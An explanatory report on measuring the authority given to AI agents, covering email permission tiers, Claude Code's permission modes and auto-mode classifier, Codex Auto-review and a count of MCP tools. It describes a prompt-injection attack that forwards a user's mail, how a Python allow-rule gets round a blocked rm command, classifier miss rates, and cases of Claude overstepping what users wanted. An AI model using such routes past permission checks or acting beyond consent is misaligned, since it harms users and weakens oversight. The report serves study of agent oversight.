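# Measuring the access, privileges and autonomy of deployed AI agents

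## What it means to grant authority to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. When people and companies connect agents to mailboxes, code repositories, payment accounts and machines, they decide, often in a settings menu, what the agent may do there and whether anyone has to approve it first. Together, these small decisions determine how much authority people have given to software.

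How much authority have AI agents been granted, and is it growing faster than economic statistics show? It could be, because a firm can give an agent a new permission without buying anything. Suppose a firm requires a clerk to approve every invoice its agent sends, then drops the requirement. Some control over the firm's correspondence has moved from the clerk to the agent, but the firm may not have bought or sold anything new.

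### The terms

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both definitions make agents hard to count, because an observer would first have to judge how independent a system is. Anthropic's empirical study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses a simpler definition, "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", which is easier to apply because an outsider can usually check whether a system has tools.

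A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or change something outside itself. Searching a calendar and deleting an appointment are both tool calls. A tool that makes a change, such as one that deletes appointments, is an action tool.

Access means the systems, data, accounts and machines an agent can reach. Privileges are the operations it may carry out on them, such as reading, editing, deleting or paying. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or directing each step; many products have an auto-approve setting that lets actions go ahead without confirmation. Delegated authority is the combination of access, privileges and autonomy that someone has granted an agent in a real deployment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegating a job involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as splitting the job into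 parts, so it raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

Capability differs from authority in that it is what a model could do if given the means. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot's ability to run a warehouse on its own does not give it permission to work unsupervised in a care home. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a financial research agent that can compose a valid request to a broker but has no authority to place orders. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives each its own numbered scale.

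Not everyone separates authority from capability in the same way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* counts an agent's tools and credentials as part of its technical capability, and reserves "authority" for what the person in charge has explicitly allowed. Under this definition, a password that an agent holds but has been told never to use adds only to its capability. A security auditor reviewing the company's accounts would list the same password as access, and most attempts at measurement resemble the auditor's because credentials leave records and instructions often do not.

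In computer security, "capability" also has an older meaning, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use some object. Saltzer and Schroeder defined it this way in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the word in the same sense and says that an AI agent's ticket should specify the resource, the allowed operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the right on, and what approval it needs. A count of permissions leaves out these details, so a right that expires tonight counts the same as one with no end date.

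### One mailbox, four grants

Consider one model connected to one person's email under four configurations.

| Configuration | Privileges | Autonomy | Model's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search and read | Reads without asking; changes nothing | Same |
| Draft for approval | Read, write drafts | A person sends every message | Same |
| Send to known contacts | Read, draft, send to addresses in the contact list | Sends without asking, within the list | Same |
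| Send and delete freely | Read, draft, send to anyone, delete | Acts without asking | Same |

Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether a delivery can move to Thursday. Under the first configuration, the agent can report the request to the mailbox's owner. Under the second, it can draft a reply for the owner to send. Under the third, it can send the reply itself because the supplier is in the contact list, but a reply to a stranger would still wait for the owner. Under the fourth, it can reply to the supplier or a stranger and then delete the thread. The model is able to write the same reply in all four cases. A stronger model would write a better one without giving the agent any more authority, although it may well do more, for good or ill, with the authority the agent already has.

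The steps between the configurations vary in size. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one outside the organisation as irreversible, so the largest step may be from drafting to sending. Permissions to delete also vary. Google has a separate permission for programs that need to erase Gmail messages permanently without first moving them to the trash.

Google's list of Gmail permissions also shows why authority is hard to determine from records. An outside program requests these permissions, which Google calls scopes, and the account's owner accepts them at sign-in. One scope allows only reading. No scope allows drafting without sending, because the scope that covers drafts also covers sending, and none limits sending to known contacts. Anyone who wants either limit has to build it into the software between the model and Gmail. Someone who counted only Gmail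 scopes could therefore record the same authority for an agent that drafts messages for a person to send and an agent that sends messages to known contacts on its own.

Commercial products have moved along this range. Anthropic's earlier documentation for its Claude connector to Gmail described it as read-only and said Claude could not create, send or modify email. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can now draft, send, reply to and forward email, and by default it asks for approval before sending. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes a menu in which the reading tools start at "Always allow" and the writing and deleting tools at "Needs approval", and the user can change either setting or block a tool. In what Anthropic calls Auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval, and actions run unless the check flags them as risky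 or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Google's sign-in screen mentions permission to send regardless of the approval setting, so two users may have given the agent the same right to send while only one of them reviews what it sends.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

A framework from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, covers many of the same ideas in different terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the risk of "loss of control", meaning events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They focused on three external factors that the people deploying a system can inspect and change today. They set capabilities aside because researchers do not agree on which ones could cause such an event, or at what level.

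Deployment context is the combination of what a system is used for and the environment in which it is used. An army might use one system to transcribe archive documents and another to help select targets. Both uses are military, but only the second is high-stakes. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the means to run code. Permissions authorise the system to exercise its capabilities through those affordances.

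Affordances correspond closely to access and the tools that provide it, and permissions correspond to privileges. The framework has no separate heading for autonomy, which falls mostly under permissions. For example, Stix and colleagues suggest that a user approve each email before it is sent, and they present this as a narrower permission to send. Measuring autonomy separately is useful because a company can switch off approval without changing any access rights, so the change would not appear in a list of those rights.

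Deployment context affects what is at stake when an agent uses its delegated authority, but it is not part of that authority. An agent with full control of a mailbox that receives newsletters has the same rights as one with full control of a mailbox that carries confidential information, but a mistake by the second could do far more harm. Even an accurate count of grants therefore does not measure risk.

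Stix and colleagues also show that an agent needs both affordances and permissions to act. An agent may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. Counting either alone will overstate what agents can do. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials may also be able to widen its own privileges, so an initial list of them may become outdated. In a claim about danger rather than measurement, they argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" as such grants grow alongside capability.

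### Least privilege

Security engineers use the principle of least privilege to decide how much authority is enough. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the principle that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access privileges their assigned tasks require. The definition predates today's agents but applies to them unchanged. The reason for the restriction is that a program without permission to delete files cannot delete them by accident, and nobody needs to investigate that program after a deletion.

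OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, distinguishes three ways of giving a language model too much authority. In its example, a user installs an assistant to summarise incoming mail, but the plugin the developer chose can also send mail. An attacker emails the user a message containing text that the model treats as an instruction to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Any one of three changes would stop the theft. The developer could correct excessive functionality by choosing a plugin that cannot send mail, excessive permissions by signing in to the mail service with read-only access, or excessive autonomy by requiring the user to press "send" on every message. OWASP also advises developers to enforce limits in the mail service or database itself, rather than leaving the model to decide what is allowed; a model told not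 to delete anything still has permission to delete.

Stix and colleagues consider a similar inbox agent, but start with broad permissions and cut them back. They remove internet access because replying to email does not strictly require it. They also remove the ability to delete emails, since archiving tidies an inbox just as well and lets the user recover the messages. They limit calendar access to free and busy hours, and file access to one folder that only the user can add files to. They acknowledge that some restrictions make the agent less useful. For example, letting it see only the current email thread reduces how much it can leak, but also how much it can help.

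That trade-off limits how useful least privilege is as a standard. An auditor can compare the permissions a payroll program has with those it needs, because its job is fixed. A general assistant's job changes with each request, so deciding the minimum permissions it needs means guessing what its user will ask for. A user who allows for a wide range of future requests is not obviously making a mistake.

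### What a measure counts

The authority an agent is granted can differ from the authority it uses. Before the attack, OWASP's mail assistant had permission to send mail but had never done so. A log of its actions would have made it look harmless because the danger lay in a permission it hadn't used. Usage still matters because it shows how far people rely on agents, and a large unused grant may only mean that someone approved access carelessly. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude uses its connection to retrieve the minimum information a request needs, although the connection grants access to the data in the user's account.

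A related distinction is between stocks, such as the number of credentials agents hold today, and flows, such as the number of actions they take per day. If a company connects 500 agents to its mailboxes in January and none afterwards, the stock stays at 500 all year, even if the number of daily actions rises or falls sharply. OWASP describes plugins that developers tried out, replaced with something better and never removed, so the agent could still call them. An unused plugin like this adds nothing to the flow but stays in the stock until somebody revokes it.

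Averages hide the cases that matter most for safety. If 1,000 agents each read their own user's mailbox, and one is then given an administrator's account that opens all 1,000, the median agent still reaches one mailbox. The mean rises only from one to about two, so neither figure would cause alarm. OWASP lists a fault of this kind, in which an extension meant for one user's documents connects through an account with access to everyone's.

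Measures of authority also depend on the denominator. Suppose nine people each approve ten messages that an agent drafts, and a tenth person lets an agent send 910 without looking. Ten per cent of users have given up approval, but 91 per cent of messages go out without it. Both figures are correct. The choice of denominator matters as much when measuring growth. If the number of users doubles and each grants as much authority as users did before, total authority doubles while authority per user stays the same.

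### Who can see what

Four kinds of source provide evidence on these quantities, and product logs are the most direct. The company that runs an agent can record which tools it called and which approvals it requested, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic, for instance, studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people. No outside researcher could have assembled this data, but Anthropic's logs cover only its own products.

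Anyone can examine public traces of AI agents, such as changes to public software projects and the tools that developers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) collects tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services, and sorts them by whether they perceive, reason or act. A published tool is evidence that someone could grant an agent a power, and download counts are better evidence that someone did. Tools that companies build for their own use do not appear in these public traces.

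Surveys can collect information from inside companies and across competing products. But they depend on respondents knowing what access and privileges their agents have, and a manager who did not set up the agents may not know. An employee using an agent without the employer's approval also has a reason not to disclose it. Official registers contain the permits and filings that regulators require for activities such as testing driverless vehicles on public roads. They can name the operator and the terms of the permission, but the public sees only what the regulator releases. Registers also cover only activities that the law requires operators to register, which generally do not include using an agent to answer email.

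## Shell access and unsupervised work in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code has produced some of the most detailed published logs of how people delegate work to software. It runs in a terminal or code editor, usually on the user's own computer. Much of its power comes from the shell, a text interface for starting programs, deleting files, installing software and connecting to other machines. An agent with unrestricted shell access can do nearly everything the user's account can, including using any passwords and keys stored on the computer.

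### How a command gets permission

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent tries to run the project's tests with `npm test`. In Manual mode, the built-in default until August 2026, Claude Code stops and shows the user the command with a short description. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve it once, approve it and stop future prompts for similar commands, switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second option, "don't ask again", saves an allow-rule in a settings file that also applies to later sessions in the same project. The rule ends in an asterisk, which stands for any text, so it also covers `npm test` with extra options. Users can also write rules by hand, including ask-rules, which always force a prompt, and deny-rules, which block a command.

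The main settings differ in who checks a shell command before it runs.

| Setting | Who decides | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, except for a built-in list of read-only commands | Ask-rules and deny-rules |
| Manual mode with an allow-rule | Nobody for commands that match the rule; the user for the rest | Ask-rules and deny-rules |
| Auto mode | A second AI model, the classifier, for most commands | Ask-rules, deny-rules and narrow allow-rules |
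| Bypass mode | Nobody | Ask-rules, deny-rules and a check on deleting critical folders |

Claude Code's permission modes determine whether the agent must ask before it acts. A separate barrier, called a sandbox, limits which files and network connections a command can reach once it runs, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Switching from Manual to bypass mode therefore gives the agent more autonomy without changing its access. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers. Even there, Claude Code normally asks before deleting something like the user's home folder, though the user can turn that prompt off with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

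In auto mode, a classifier compares each proposed command with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages: a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve something it should block, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might plant instructions. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live production systems, but lets the agent install software the project already lists. Edits to most files inside the project skip the classifier. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

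### What a Python rule lets through

An allow-rule matches the text of a command. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with "python". A short Python script can delete a folder, upload a file, read stored passwords or start another shell command, and the agent can write that script just before running it.

If a user blocks the deletion command `rm` but allows Python, Claude Code will refuse to run `rm -rf reports`, but it will not ask for approval before running a Python script that deletes the same folder. Only a control outside the permission rules, such as a sandbox or the limits on the user's account, would stop the script. Allowing Node.js, which runs JavaScript, has the same effect.

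Approving one command at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show enough about what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

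UpGuard (2026), a security company, counted such rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. Unlike logs of actions, these files show what people have allowed Claude Code to do. UpGuard found that 14.5 per cent of the files allowed any Python command, 14.4 per cent any Node.js command, 22.2 per cent any `rm` command and 2.6 per cent any command passed to a new shell. Only 1.1 per cent contained a deny-rule. Developers usually keep these files out of shared projects, so people who published theirs may be less careful than most. UpGuard also treats each file as a separate user, although one person can have files in several projects.

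### The February 2026 study

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sets of logs. In the Claude Code logs, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only in one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. The second set was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The API serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link their calls into sessions, so it had to judge each call in isolation.

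Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because a rapid influx of users changed the mix of users, and because people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks.

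Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of their sessions with full auto-approve. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, combined with some people changing a default that didn't suit them. But the increase doesn't establish that experience changed anyone's mind, because the users who reached 750 sessions may differ from those who didn't. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who got there before the study came out on 18 February had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before.

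Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. Anthropic argues that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, interrupting when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but not every interruption is supervision. Of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic grouped by reason, 32 per cent involved missing context or corrections, 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came from users who already had enough help. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt, so the rate per turn could rise even if nobody watched more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, proposes a more worrying hypothesis for future work, that people who watch and interrupt review approval requests less carefully.

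In the API sample, 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls, and 0.8 per cent (about 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible. Claude assigned these labels from the text around each call. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

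Humans were involved in 67 per cent of tool calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent for the simplest. Because the sample consists of calls, an agent that edits files all day counts far more heavily than one that sends a single email.

Claude also scored every call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale runs from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

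The scores can show that one group of calls looked riskier than another, but not that a call scored 4 was twice as risky as one scored 2, because Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement. The autonomy score also doesn't measure what an agent is permitted to do. Routine system monitoring, for example, averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and an agent can do that work with very few privileges.

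### Turn length and the "deployment overhang"

Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, though long turns attract attention because they look like long stretches of unsupervised work. By this measure, an agent that starts a test suite and waits 40 minutes for the result would be far more autonomous than one that deletes 30 cloud databases in 20 seconds. A long turn can also contain dozens of human approvals, because approving a command lets the turn continue. Faster models shorten turns without reducing an agent's autonomy, and Anthropic had just released a mode that produced output 2.5 times as quickly.

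Other studies measure duration differently. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* timed whole Claude Code sessions and found a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, and added up the time each person's agents worked in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work. At the 99th percentile, the recent figure was about 71 hours a day, which is possible because several agents can run at once.

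The number of agents a person runs in parallel is probably a better indicator of supervision than the length of a turn, since nobody can read five streams of commands at the same time. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's users had at least five agents running at once at some point in a week, while 67.4 per cent of users at other organisations never ran more than one. To measure autonomy directly, though, a company would have to count the actions that ran without a person's approval and record their type.

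Anthropic used turn length to argue that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic reasoned that better models were probably not the only cause. Among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

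The comparison with METR is the weakest of these arguments, and Anthropic acknowledges that the numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's five-hour figure is the time a person would need for a task, which a model may finish in minutes. A 50 per cent success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone with anything valuable. The figures from Anthropic's staff are better evidence because they measure results and supervision together, though Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

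Later data fit the claim loosely. Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports an Anthropic figure that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Approval prompts were evidently limiting how long the agent worked. However, auto mode is designed to remove interruptions, so some of that increase is guaranteed, and longer runs don't show that the agent can handle them safely. Showing an overhang in this sense would require measuring the failure rate at each level of autonomy and agreeing on what rate is acceptable.

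### What people approved by August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) presents new figures to explain the change, and each figure has a different base.

| Figure | Percentage of what | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts shown to users | Leaves out commands that ran without a prompt |
| 49.5% with a manually created shell allow-rule | Active command-line users, June 2026 | Includes narrow rules |
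| 25% starting in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | Counts heavy users many times |
| 13.6% caught by people, 89% by auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands, one per tester | Test environment, with nothing at stake |
| 6.3% with serious unrequested harm under manual approval, 2.4% under auto mode | Sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged | Not a percentage of all sessions |

In its breakdown of the allow-rules, Anthropic writes that 5 per cent "allow any shell command outright" and another 43 per cent have rules for Python, Node.js or similar. The wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule has given the agent close to free use of the shell. In the second, the two groups make up about 24 per cent of active users. UpGuard's lower percentages fit the second reading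 better, but its files are at least five months older. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, a pace that could not continue for much more than a year.

A 97 per cent approval rate could reflect approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves around 99 per cent of requests, and presents the figure as a sign that the reviewer is usable. Anthropic adds that its users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. These users don't click yes to everything, but they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, which rarely applies to a command like `npm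 test`, so the figure doesn't show that they review commands carefully.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

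Testers also became less attentive during a session. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. People protecting their own files might do better than testers in a borrowed environment, but they would have to do several times better to match auto mode.

Independent research supports the finding about people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's proper limits. Policies they wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than deciding on each action individually or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Based on their own 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno and colleagues recommend that software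 not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. The "Don't ask again" option does this by turning a single approval into a lasting rule.

### How much safer auto mode is

The harm figures come from sessions in May and June 2026 on accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each flagged session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

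This comparison depends on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the systems flag all six. If they flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, then 6 per cent of the flagged manual sessions are seriously harmful and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto mode sessions are, although the two modes are equally harmful overall. Anthropic's account doesn't show that this happened, but the published percentages don't rule it out. Users at that point had also chosen auto mode themselves, and may have used it for different work. But the comparison also puts auto mode at a disadvantage, because its sessions tend to run longer and so offer more chances for something to go wrong.

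Auto mode performed worse on real cases than on obvious dangers. Before the August release, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people using bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

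Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even in bypass mode, which has no classifier, only 0.09 per cent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Independent researchers have also tested auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests it, and Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports working attacks on it.

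There is strong evidence that a classifier catches more than a tired person clicking through prompts, but much weaker evidence that it is good enough to protect important systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the argument about fatigue but notes that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, rather than look for a better way to judge each action.

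### The change of default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. On 28 September it extended the change to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider, according to the changelog in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had set their own default kept it, though some saw a prompt in Claude Code offering to switch. Scripted runs, and sessions in organisations with a special configuration for health data, still start in Manual mode.

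Users who had never touched the setting had to approve most shell commands before the change and very few after it. Anthropic's decision gave their agents more autonomy without any action from them. Some other users' agents lost authority. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, so the classifier now checks Python commands that used to run unseen, and users who accept the offer to leave bypass mode gain a check they didn't have before. Overall, agents probably gained autonomy, because the new default moved users out of Manual mode automatically but out of bypass mode only if they agreed.

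Auto mode also means that later figures can't be compared directly with the February series. If Anthropic repeated its auto-approve measure and counted auto mode as auto-approval, the share would jump in August. If it counted only bypass mode, the share might fall as people moved to auto mode, even though fewer people were approving commands. Turn length has a similar problem, because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Turns would probably get longer, and questions rarer, even if the models and tasks stayed the same.

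The approval rate would also change meaning. In auto mode, the prompts that still reach a person come mostly from unusual situations, such as an ask-rule, an attempt to delete a critical folder or a run of blocked commands. If users rejected 20 per cent of those, that would not necessarily mean they were paying more attention than when they rejected 3 per cent of all prompts. In a log, "approved" might now mean that a person read the command, that they clicked without reading it, or that a classifier allowed it. A data series that spans August 2026 would need to count shell commands and separate those allowed by a person, a rule, a classifier or nobody.

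### Data from Codex

Codex has gone through a similar change, starting from a different default. It can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands inside a sandbox without asking, but it needs approval for anything outside. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends those approval requests to a separate agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

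These numbers aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two products request approval in different situations. Codex asks only when an action would go outside its sandbox, whereas Claude Code in Manual mode asks about most commands that could change something. OpenAI's employees are also unusual users. Trębacz and colleagues found familiar habits among them, including a "sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with "python", but gave no figure. One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

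OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate for privileges, since the agent gets no new folder or network access. But the agent's autonomy still increases, because 717 of the 720 requests that would have waited for a person are now handled without one.

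## The UK AI Security Institute's count of agent tools

The logs from Claude Code and Codex each cover one company's product. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, tried to cover many companies' agents by counting the tools developers publish for them. Stein's March 2026 study, *How are AI agents used?*, covers 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

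### How an agent gets a tool

An MCP server is a small program that connects an AI application to something outside it, such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. According to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), the application requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, required inputs and usually a description. The application passes this list to the model. If a user then asks for a meeting on Friday, the model picks a tool such as `create_event` and fills in the date. The application sends that request to the server, which adds the meeting and returns the result.

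Since the model has to choose from this list, developers describe their tools in plain language, and many publish the descriptions with the code. An outsider can learn that an agent connected to a particular calendar server could delete appointments, without seeing the agent at work. Published tools can also show what agents are able to do before AI companies add the same features to their own apps. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its app in April 2025, and OpenAI did so that August.

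Stein calls the set of actions that an agent's tools make possible the agent's "action space". The study treats autonomy separately because it depends on how someone configures the agent. The count is therefore evidence about access and privileges, but not about who approves the agent's actions.

### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a kind of public bookmark). Stein then added servers from Smithery, an online directory. Two well-known lists of MCP servers contained no others, which suggests that the search had found the prominent ones.

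The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the rest and discard documentation and unrelated code. A server also had to define its tools clearly in its description or README (a software project's introductory page). That left 19,388 servers, mostly from GitHub.

Stein dated each server by when it was created but read its list of tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a server launched in December 2024 could only read files, and its developer added an editing tool the following summer, the study would count the editing tool from December 2024. If many servers added action tools after launch, the early figures for these tools are too high and the true rise was steeper than the published one.

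### Sorting the tools

Claude then sorted the tools into three classes, using a scheme from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools gather information, reasoning tools plan or analyse, and action tools change something outside the agent. The action class includes tools that run code, log in, control a browser, make phone calls, direct other agents or move physical objects.

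Claude also labelled each server as narrow or general. A narrow server works in a fixed setting, such as one company's payment service, while a general one gives an agent access to a whole computer or the web. Each tool gets its server's label.

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
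| General | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

The action class can include some fairly passive behaviour. Claude's instructions classify website automation as action, so a tool that clicks through a site may count as an action tool even when the agent uses it only to read.

To find out what kind of work the tools support, Claude matched each one to one of the 18,796 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It first picked one of 12 broad areas, then a smaller group within that area, then a single task. Each task belongs to an occupation, and O*NET includes survey answers from workers in each occupation about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein used these answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, as a measure of stakes. The score describes the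 occupation rather than the tool, and tools for high-stakes occupations mostly do the less dangerous parts of the job. For example, a medical tool might process images but not authorise prescriptions.

Finally, Stein weighted the tools by monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the two public registries from which developers usually install such programs.

### What the downloads show

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. (AISI's web summary of *How are AI agents used?* gives the starting figure as 24 per cent.) Among servers from registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. These companies published only 8,469 of the tools, but their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

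General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of the general-purpose downloads involved action tools. Stein attributes much of the shift towards action to programs that control browsers and computers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. The change was in what people chose to install. Only 36 per cent of the tools developers published are action tools, and the general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21 per cent throughout.

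The shares also don't show how much total downloads grew, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If the action share in January was still close to 27 per cent, downloads of action tools grew roughly 420-fold, while downloads of all other tools also grew, by more than 80-fold. The number of published tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000 over the same period, but this running total includes servers that their developers have since abandoned.

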